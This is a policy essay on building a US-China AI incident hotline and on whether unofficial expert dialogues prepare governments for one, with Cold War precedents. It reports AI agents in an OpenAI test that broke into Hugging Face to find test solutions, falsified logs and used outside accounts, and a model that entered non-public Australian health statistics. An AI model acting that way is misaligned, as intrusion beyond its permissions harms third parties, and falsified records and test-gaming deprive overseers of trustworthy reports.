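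He Lifeng and Scott Bessent would have to strike that bargain, since they already negotiate about both trade and AI. An unofficial group has no chips to offer, but before either government is ready to discuss a sale, it could start building and testing the devices that would let the two men agree to one.

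## What a crisis hotline needs before it can work

A warning line would require much smaller concessions from both governments than a limit on training, because neither would have to give up chips or admit inspectors. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. The line would not slow AI development, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. It helps only if a true message reaches the right people quickly and they believe it.

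### From the first alarm to a reply

Suppose that an AI agent built by an American company accidentally breaks into a Chinese network. A warning would have to get through seven steps:

1. The company detects the intrusion. It may see odd activity on its own systems without realising that an agent has got out, or whose network it has entered.
2. The company tells its government. Its lawyers may want to finish an investigation first, and the law may not require a report at all.
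3. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to pass on. Without an agreed threshold, they may spend days arguing about it.
4. Someone with authority sends the message. If a cabinet secretary has to approve it, it waits until the agencies agree on what it may reveal.
5. Chinese officials authenticate it. They need to know that neither a hacker nor an AI agent wrote it, so the line should not run over networks that the agent might have entered.
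6. They believe it. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.
7. They act on it. A message to the foreign ministry achieves little if military hackers have already retaliated.

If each step had an 80% chance of working in time (an invented figure), the whole warning would succeed about 21% of the time. Perfect equipment for authenticating messages would raise that only to 26%.

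The usual model for a crisis hotline is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which exchange standard-form notices around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed 2026) points out that these notices concern the two governments' own actions. A government knows what its missile forces are doing, but it learns what a private laboratory's AI agents have done only if the laboratory reports it. American oversight of AI companies is light, and some of the hacking incidents of 2026 became known only because companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed concludes that copying the nuclear centres is pointless without domestic regulation.

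Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the hotline anyway because it will take time to build and AI risks are growing quickly. They seem to be right not to wait for better reporting, because a country that has just discovered an intruder could also use the hotline to ask questions. But the other government can answer those questions only if it can get information from its own companies.

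### If the agents had entered a Chinese network

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how long the first steps can take. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them. Most of the dates in this table come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which took them from an OpenAI presentation. The last column gives the most Washington could have told Beijing if the victim had been Chinese.

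| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Washington could have said |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | The agents overload an internal OpenAI service, and OpenAI revokes the credentials they had used | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents attacked it | Nothing about who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own systems | An OpenAI test has gone wrong |
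| 20 July | OpenAI learns that the two attacks are one incident | OpenAI's agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | Which test it was, and some of the models |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish independent findings | What outside experts think the agents were trying to do |

Suppose the agents had looked for the answers on ModelScope, a similar platform run by Alibaba. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious security incidents to the authorities within hours. If Alibaba had noticed the attack as it happened, the Chinese government could have known about it by 13 July, a week before anyone in Washington could have named the culprit.

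The real delay might well have been longer. OpenAI connected the two attacks only because it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them after the break-in. OpenAI might not have known anyone to ask at Alibaba. Even with an American victim, the US government had limited information. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement, but on 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's notice of 21 July does not mention whether or when OpenAI told the US government.

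Beijing might also have called first. If a Chinese official had asked on 14 July whether the United States was behind the attack, an American official could have denied it in good faith, then had to admit a week later that an American company was responsible, which would have made the denial look like a lie. "We are checking" would be a safer answer, but only if Washington could check. To do that, an official would need to send technical details from the Chinese logs to every major American laboratory and get replies within hours.

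An admission alone would not prove that the attack was an accident. Details that matched Alibaba's records would show that the sender knew about the attack, but a sender that had ordered it would know those details too. The most persuasive evidence would be hard for a guilty government to fake. For example, the same agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems, and outside researchers could examine the records of the test. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered the attack, and that such evidence would turn up in 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. Finding it would lower the chance of a deliberate attack to about 11%. Beijing would also want to know what had happened to any stolen data. If an American intelligence agency kept a copy, an accidental theft would start to look intentional.

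The early evidence would contain mistakes. The agents had falsified logs, and Hugging Face corrected its own account several times. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later changed the stated length of the attack, and on 30 July corrected its description of third parties' involvement. In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the test solutions, but METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Security researchers expect corrections like these, but a suspicious official in Beijing could easily take them as evidence of a cover-up. The sender of a first message should therefore separate what it knows from what it is guessing, and say when the next message will come.

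Some incidents take much longer to become public. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model read records about individual patients. The public learned of the breach in September, about three months after it happened. It is less clear when Australian officials first heard of it. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington was behind the breach. Chinese officials who found an American AI agent in a health database would have much more reason to suspect Washington, and three months without word from the US government would increase their suspicion.

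### What counts as an incident

The two governments agreed on a two-way line without defining what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify.

Experts have suggested quite different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh would include any discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". Applied to a few cases, these thresholds give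 different answers:

| Event | Triolo | Chan | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a hospital abroad | Report | Report | Report |
| Agents break into a foreign model platform | Report | Probably not | Unclear |
| An agent reads non-public health statistics abroad | Report | No | No |
| Criminals steal a frontier model's weights and spread them | Not on this trigger | Not until they do harm | Report |

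A low threshold would produce many warnings. On 28 July OpenAI listed four accounts on other services that its agents had used during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more from other tests. If each had belonged to a Chinese user, Triolo's trigger could have produced a series of messages about minor break-ins. Officials who receive many trivial warnings may be slow to open a serious one. But a high threshold could exclude the ModelScope case, in which nobody died and the financial loss might have been small, even though Beijing would badly want an explanation. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers that govern when and how officials use the channel. Officials could apply that idea by reporting minor intrusions in a weekly list and reserving urgent warnings for incidents that are still spreading or could look like an attack by a state.

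The two governments may also disagree about what is harmful. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the party's rule as well as to international security. If an American AI agent posted banned political material on thousands of Chinese accounts, Chinese officials might consider it an emergency, while American officials might find it merely embarrassing. If the hotline agreement defines harm as only physical and economic, Chinese officials could lose interest because it leaves out one of their main worries. If the definition covers political speech, American officials will probably refuse to sign the agreement.

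Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude arguments about attribution (who was responsible). This would make it easier for each side to send a warning without admitting legal fault. But after an intrusion, Beijing would first want to know whether the US government had ordered it. A standard form could include a field for whether the sender's government knew about or authorised the activity, with "unknown" as an option.

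### Who answers and what they can reveal

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from CAISI, which already works with the main American laboratories. For the Chinese end, they suggest the internet regulator (the CAC), either with the foreign ministry or alone. But the Treasury and He Lifeng's economic team now lead the official talks. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what should happen after a warning.

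The economic officials can reach their presidents, but they can't be expected to judge in the middle of the night whether an AI agent is still active. Triolo told VOA that the line would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. He also thinks both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 already sets deadlines for reporting certain critical incidents, but those reports go to the state's emergency services office, so a warning that starts there would still have to reach Washington.

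Political support for a national duty to report is uncertain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A domestic reporting rule wouldn't give China or the UN any power over American companies, but a company that dislikes the rule could call it the first step towards that.

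A civilian line would also miss some of the most dangerous misunderstandings. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, retells a CNN story about an American special operations analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. No agent had escaped and no company had anything to report. Asking Beijing about the cargo might have helped, but American officers might not have trusted the answer, and the question would have revealed that they were tracking the ship.

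Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a case in which a military AI system misbehaves and American commanders want to assure China's armed forces that it is unintended. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military line for such incidents. He did so in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security centre have run since 2019, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are often the first to suffer when relations worsen. Both kinds of line may be necessary, since a civilian official can explain a company's mistake but can't order a ship to turn back. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, whoever receives the first message.

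Every useful message reveals sensitive information. To help Alibaba stop the agents, Washington might have to describe a software flaw that the vendor had not yet fixed, which Chinese hackers could then use elsewhere. In return, Beijing would have to reveal what it had noticed, and therefore how well it watches its own networks. Triolo thinks the line's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. They could agree in advance to use warnings only for defence, but neither could easily check that the other was complying. The sender could also start by listing the accounts to block and the addresses to watch, then explain the flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

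### Washington and Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded American and Soviet leaders that they needed a faster way to communicate. On 26 October, Nikita Khrushchev sent John F. Kennedy a long letter offering a way to end the crisis. It took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full, because embassy staff had to translate, encode and transmit it in parts. A tougher message from Khrushchev came by public radio the next morning, before Kennedy had answered the first. The Soviet ambassador recalled that his urgent cables left the embassy with a Western Union courier on a bicycle.

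The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement for a direct line on 20 June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It used a pair of teleprinter links. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate and think, and operators tested the equipment every hour. Regular tests matter for an AI hotline too, because a connection that people use every day is much less likely to fail in an emergency.

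Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the line in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, exchanging about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders could have concluded that the Americans were joining the war, so Johnson used the line to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why.

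This is very close to what supporters of an AI hotline hope for, but Johnson had the advantage of commanding the aircraft and knowing their purpose before he wrote. On 13 July 2026, nobody in Washington could have written an equivalent message about OpenAI's agents, however good the hotline was.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and a separate defence line in 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice. That may be acceptable for a planned conversation between ministers. But in July 2026 the agents finished their break-in in less than 13 hours, so a call requested when it began would have taken place after it was over.

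The larger problem has been silence in a crisis:

- In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. Calls on the leaders' line went unanswered, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton until about a week later.
- On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died and the American plane made an emergency landing in China. Calls on the line again went unanswered. The American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to reach officials who could discuss it, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.
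- In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It did not formally suspend the defence line, but Elmgren and Koh say the cancellations left the line effectively unusable.
- On 4 February 2023, an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China refused. The two countries' top generals did not talk until December.

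In 2023, China's defence ministry said it had declined a call because the United States, by using force against what the ministry called a civilian airship, had failed to create the right atmosphere. Elmgren and Koh similarly interpret China's silence in 2022 as a signal of displeasure. If they are right, China might refuse to talk because it is angry about the incident that the call is meant to explain.

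A more charitable explanation is that officials could not speak until their leaders had agreed what to say. In 2001, those leaders first had to work out what had happened in the air from the reports of a military that had just lost a pilot. An official who answered too early could have contradicted what Jiang said the next day. Decisions in Beijing have become more centralised since, so this problem may be worse now.

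Chinese strategists also object to crisis lines on principle, sometimes comparing them to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They want American ships and planes to stay away from China's coast, and suspect that a reliable way to manage accidents would encourage Americans to come closer. Elmgren and Koh point out that Beijing has also used its participation in earlier mechanisms to seek concessions.

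An escaped AI agent may still be doing damage when a warning arrives, whereas a call to Beijing after the embassy bombing could bring an apology but couldn't undo the explosion. A warning about an agent could tell Chinese engineers which accounts to close within the next hour, so Beijing would have a practical reason to read it even while refusing to talk to the Americans. A written line would suit this better, because technical staff could receive a warning without a minister agreeing to a conversation. The governments could also agree that whoever is on duty will confirm receipt within half an hour, without commenting on the contents.

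### Could an unreliable line be worse than none?

A hotline that nobody answers could do harm. American officials who trusted it might put off building other ways to reach Beijing, and in a crisis they might waste their first hours waiting for a reply. They might also mistake a cautious official's silence for preparation for war. A laboratory might take more risks with its tests if it assumed diplomats could explain an accident away. Al-Sayed also worries that treating incidents as a matter between governments will distract people from the companies whose failures caused them.

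The Chinese record makes this a serious objection, and friendly relations in 2026 don't resolve it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump has two years left in office. A hotline that works because two presidents like each other may fail under the next president, or in the next dispute over chips.

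But the objection is mostly about how much people rely on a line. The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 didn't stop Americans from trying ambassadors, and both crises ended without fighting. Officials who use a line routinely can find out before a crisis that nobody answers it. If Chinese staff took three days to answer a test message, American officials would know to plan for silence. They should also agree beforehand on what to do if nobody replies within an hour, such as sending the same text through the embassy and the defence line. A hotline is probably better than none if officials test it every day and never rely on it alone, but it could well be worse than none if the governments announce it at a summit and then don't use it.

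Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI as well as build confidence. Officials who had to write a joint form for reporting incidents would soon learn which of their agencies could fill it in.

### What outsiders can add

Scholars and scientists can't staff a government hotline, order a company to report or promise that Beijing will answer. Another group urging the two sides to set up a hotline would add almost nothing, since the leaders have already agreed to the idea. The remaining work is more technical, and both governments are short of people who can do it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that Washington and Beijing are still forming their positions and recruiting experts, and should bring in outsiders to fill gaps in their knowledge.

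Shared definitions are the easiest place to start. Elmgren and Koh suggest adapting existing work, including the reporting framework of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and a public database of AI incidents. A small group of Chinese and American specialists could take 20 real incidents, decide separately which they would report, and compare their answers. They would learn more from the disagreements than from another statement of principles, and officials could use the results without revealing secrets. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue has already produced proposals on red lines around nuclear systems and on what "meaningful human control" should mean, though neither government has officially endorsed them.

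Exercises would test the later steps. Organisers could give one team the Chinese victim's logs, another the American company's incomplete information, and both the real dates from July. The Chinese team would have to decide on day three whether to retaliate, a week before the American team could know what had happened. Retired officials could play the ministers at first, but the exercise would be much more useful if the people who will staff the line took part. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular official meetings modelled on the two militaries' maritime safety talks. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Even talks like these can break down for a while, as the maritime ones did when China cancelled them in 2022.

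Direct contacts between technical teams may help the most. On 20 July, two American security teams solved a problem in one exchange that neither had solved alone, without a government hotline. If OpenAI's security team knew whom to call at Alibaba, Moonshot or China's national computer emergency team, it might discover a similar accident days before a formal notice could reach Beijing. Lawyers on both sides would have to approve such contacts in advance, and Chinese employees would need permission to answer a foreign company during a crisis. An outside group could list the contacts, agree on what they may share and check every few months that someone still answers.

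## Whether trusted links must be built years ahead

Anyone can compile a list of phone numbers in a few days, but defenders of channels say that the trust behind it takes years, so people who wait for a crisis will start too late. They use the word "trust" for three different things:

- Personal trust is the belief that a particular person is honest and can keep a confidence. It usually grows through repeated meetings.
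- Shared concepts are terms and methods that both sides understand in the same way, such as what "human control" means or how to read a sensor. Experts have to work these out, but their successors can use them once they are in writing.
- Authority to speak is permission to speak for a government, or at least a reliable way to reach someone who has it. A leader can grant it in an afternoon and withdraw it just as quickly.

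How long a trusted link takes to build depends on whether it needs personal trust, shared concepts or authority from leaders, and on whether people can build these at the same time. Suppose, using invented figures, that personal trust takes two years, shared concepts take four years and authority takes six months. A link that needs all three takes four years if people can build them at the same time. It takes six and a half years if they have to build them one after another, because nobody will discuss sensitive concepts with strangers and no leader will grant authority until the experts have results. A link that needs only authority takes six months.

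### Physicists, seismologists and weapons laboratories

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. Seven were American, three were Soviet and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, was Chinese. The Pugwash conferences continued throughout the Cold War. Soviet scientists needed official approval to attend, which limited what they could say but meant they could report to people in power.

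Historians credit the conferences mainly with supplying ideas. In 1962, five years after the first meeting, American and Soviet participants suggested sealed seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could detect underground nuclear tests without many foreign inspectors. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them on Soviet soil. But the two governments still couldn't agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground, didn't use the stations.

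Another idea took longer to gain acceptance. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected this argument when he met Lyndon Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives contacts between scientists part of the credit. Soviet leaders also worried about the cost and about American technology, so it is hard to say how much those contacts mattered.

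Personal trust can also fail to produce results. In 1967, Henry Kissinger used a Pugwash contact to send a peace proposal to North Vietnam. One of the two Frenchmen who carried it, Raymond Aubrac, had been a friend of Ho Chi Minh since 1946. Washington had authorised the message and Ho received the two men, but the exchange collapsed within months because the two governments wanted different things.

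Chinese scientists stopped attending the Pugwash conferences in the early 1960s, as China fell out with the Soviet Union, and didn't return until the 1980s. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, so foreigners lacked this link when they had the most reason to use it.

The seismologists who prepared for a complete test ban relied much more on shared methods than on friendship. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War took only seven weeks to design a monitoring network with about 170 land stations, but nobody had tested the system. A few months later, American scientists produced new data suggesting that the network would miss many more explosions than the experts had thought. Soviet officials suspected that the data were an excuse to avoid a treaty.

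In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to do this more carefully. Governments nominated its members, who could discuss seismology but not negotiate. They worked out how to record and exchange data, then tested their system in international trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When governments began negotiating a complete nuclear test ban in January 1994, they already had most of a seismic monitoring system, and they finished the treaty in September 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its monitoring stations have detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

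The group is the best precedent for technical work that begins before governments want an agreement. Such work need not take as long as the group's 20 years, from 1976 to 1996, which included long periods when no government was ready to sign anything. The 1984 trial lasted about two months. Engineers who wanted to test AI verification equipment together might need only a few years.

The closest nuclear precedent for a US-China AI channel is also the most discouraging. In the mid-1990s, the American weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began working with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed verification and how to guard nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this in Beijing. In about four years, the two sides had built personal trust, developed shared methods and obtained official permission.

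The exchange ended within a year of the demonstration. The scientists still trusted one another, but they had lost their authority to meet. Los Alamos dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, in March 1999, and in May a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The most serious theft it alleged dated from before the exchange began. Lee later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. This did not restore the exchange, but the two governments slowly resumed official work on nuclear security and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

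These cases may make unofficial work look better than it is, because people write more about successes than failures. Pugwash won a Nobel Peace Prize, but a dialogue that ends after a few meetings leaves almost no record. Suppose 20 dialogues begin and three succeed. If historians write about all three successes and only two of the failures, the success rate looks like 60% when it is 15%.

### What Brookings and Tsinghua built

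The oldest well-documented US-China dialogue on AI and national security began in October 2019. In Brookings' January 2025 webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, members of both teams explained how it worked. By then they had held 11 rounds, in third countries or online.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said that it published nothing for the first few years, so participants could speak without worrying about the public reaction. He also said that dinners and conversations outside the formal sessions helped. The pandemic soon moved the meetings online, and he thought the group was lucky to have met in person first. The first round was in October 2019, so the participants had at most a few months together before travel stopped. That seems to have been enough to keep them talking for years, which suggests that people who want to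 meet can build useful personal trust quickly.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these might have been the most useful thing the teams did, because they showed that the other side understood the dangers. An American who believes that Chinese engineers don't understand them has a reason to rush unsafe military systems into service, since the Chinese will presumably do the same.

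The teams also practised for crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford wrote scenarios about accidents with AI weapons, some involving nuclear weapons. She did not reveal which country had caused the accident, so participants had less reason to defend their own side. Later, Chinese and American participants played war games on the same team.

Agreeing on terms was the slowest part. The teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, four years and ten months after their first round. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined the terminology group in September 2023, told the webinar that working on terms such as "meaningful human control" showed the teams where their views of risk differed. Her colleague Xiao Qian said they were encouraged by the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint nuclear glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. Those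 governments had already published a first edition in 2015, so they had a usable glossary seven years earlier.

Almost everything known about the dialogue comes from its participants and its funder. Xiao believed it had met its original aims, but admitted that tension between the two countries had limited progress. Schneider said the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for Chinese equivalents. After five years of meetings, the Chinese participants still disagreed about artificial general intelligence, the danger that most worries American safety researchers. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to it, while Dong said many Chinese professors expected breakthroughs within about five years.

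A year and a half later, Ryan Hass of Brookings said progress had been "very jagged", with some seemingly useless meetings followed by sudden improvement. If he is right, a funder who ends a dialogue after one bad year may do so just before it becomes useful. But organisers could make the same argument for a dialogue that will never become useful.

Privacy helped participants speak, but it also makes their work harder for others to use. In November 2026, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war were still lacking, although the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been working on such scenarios for years.

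### What the scientists' dialogues have produced

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao were already well known when they launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The group issued its red-lines statement in Beijing only five months after its first meeting, perhaps because scientists who know each other's work need less time to trust each other.

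The group has met five times, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026):

| Meeting | Main message |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Countries should coordinate research and rules on AI safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI development should have red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI may not follow its developers' intentions, so countries should cooperate |
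| London, April 2026 | States should jointly prevent cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists |

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the Venice statement the group's most substantive consensus so far. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, so its assessment is not independent.

The London statement was more specific. Its signatories expected people with very limited resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments to set, in a legal agreement rather than through promises, the levels of hacking skill at which an AI system would have to be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They also wanted leading AI countries, especially the United States and China, to share signs of AI-enabled attacks. Such sharing would come close to an incident channel, though the proposal was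 mainly about human attackers, not AI agents that escape from a laboratory.

The statements show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree, but they are much weaker evidence that governments have changed what they do. The clearest result is probably the Chinese AI safety association whose origins Singer and colleagues traced. Yao and Xue Lan helped found it, and it appeared 15 months after the Bletchley Park summit. Their foreign contacts helped, but so did their access to Chinese officials, which had taken decades to build.

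The dialogues also involve many of the same people. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the 14 members of the steering committee for a scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. They include all four founders of IDAIS, along with Xue, Meserole and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. People who already know each other can act quickly, but if Yao and Xue retired or lost their access, several dialogues would be weakened at the same time.

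### Geneva had authority but little preparation

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 had Biden and Xi's authorisation, which the unofficial groups lacked. But attendees told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese delegates dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides had arrived with different agendas and different ideas of what they would achieve.

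By the time of the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years. In April, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* had promised that the two teams would support both governments. The talks still went worse than one would expect if trusted links were enough to prepare officials.

There are at least two explanations. Diplomats may have failed to settle an agenda, which takes authority and a few weeks of calls rather than years of building trust. Or Chinese officials may have cared more about chips, in which case better preparation would have revealed the disagreement earlier but not removed it. David Edelman of MIT, a member of the unofficial dialogue, seems to accept both limits on what such talks can do. He said an unofficial dialogue could never provide better access than official talks and could at best contribute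 better ideas. He also said that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and that governments can disown whatever the scholars suggest.

### Who prepared the 2024 nuclear statement?

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the official talks as modest and this affirmation as the most significant of them. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, called it the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's security risks, though he acknowledged that it might sound easy to agree on.

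The main people who connect the presidents' endorsement of human control over nuclear launches to unofficial work took part in that work or paid for it. Colin Kahl, who led the American team at the Brookings dialogue, told the January 2025 webinar that the teams had agreed on this principle. He said he was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed it, but did not say that the dialogue had caused them to do so. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went further and said that the leaders' progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

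American officials didn't need the glossary to reach their position, though its publication three months before the statement is consistent with some influence. In October 2022, the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment as the United States, Britain and France. Kahl was a senior Pentagon official until 2023, so he may have brought American policy into the dialogue as much as he took ideas from it.

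The White House text, reprinted in Blätter's *Dokumente zum Zeitgeschehen*, credits "a candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and each country's support for the other's resolutions at the United Nations. Governments rarely thank scholars in such texts, so the omission of the unofficial dialogue is only weak evidence that it didn't contribute.

It is unclear why Beijing agreed. Chinese scholars who had spent five years discussing human control with Americans could have assured their officials that the sentence was not a trap. But Sullivan's negotiations could also have persuaded those officials, or Xi could have wanted a friendly result from his last meeting with Biden without giving up much. No public document shows a Chinese official using the dialogue's work. The unofficial teams probably made the statement a little easier to reach, but the evidence does not show that they produced it.

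Sullivan said the agreement broke "the seal" on doing something together about AI. The official dialogue lapsed within weeks because the next administration had little interest in it. The people who had negotiated the agreement still knew their Chinese counterparts but could no longer speak for the United States.

### Why official talks revived in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). By mid-May, American and Chinese officials were quietly discussing an emergency line. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, an American official told reporters that the two sides had not yet decided what form the line would take or how formal it would be. On 25 September,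 171 days after Anthropic's announcement, the two governments published their agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng prepared the US-China AI dialogue alongside their trade talks. They met in New York on 20 September with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and most of the agenda was economic. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the meeting as the eighth round of the two sides' economic and trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence.

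One interpretation is that a frightening model and interested leaders were enough to get officials talking, and that years of unofficial dialogues made little difference. Those dialogues continued through 2025 without reviving the official talks, but officials began discussing an emergency line within about five weeks of the Mythos announcement. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks". Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

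The other interpretation is that Mythos determined only the timing of the agreement, and earlier conversations determined its content. The idea of an emergency line predated 2026. Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about one in November 2023. The Chinese officials who dismissed runaway AI in Geneva had also had two more years to hear from people like Yao and Xue. Leaders in a hurry usually choose from proposals that already exist. Jess Gorkin, an American magazine editor, had been campaigning for a hotline to Moscow since 1960, two years before the Cuban missile crisis made leaders want one.

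The first interpretation explains the timing better. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 also shocked Washington, but Washington saw it as a threat from a competitor, and no official talks followed. A shock probably leads to official talks only if it makes both governments feel vulnerable to the same thing. Edelman similarly said that mutual interest, not mutual trust, had kept the Brookings dialogue going.

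There is little evidence that unofficial dialogues supplied the negotiators. Bessent, Greer and He are not known as veterans of AI dialogues, and there is no public sign that they relied on one. But Bessent and He had first negotiated over tariffs in Geneva in May 2025, so they had spent 16 months learning what the other could deliver before they took up AI. This supports the defenders' claim that relationships matter, but suggests that the relationship need not be about AI. It also means that a trade negotiator may be a better link than a scientist when the task is to get two presidents to agree.

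Better evidence could separate the two interpretations:

- Briefing papers from before 7 April 2026 would show whether officials already had proposals from unofficial dialogues on their desks.
- Early drafts of the September agreement might contain unusual terms from the glossary or another joint paper. Sheehan used this kind of evidence to trace Chinese regulations.
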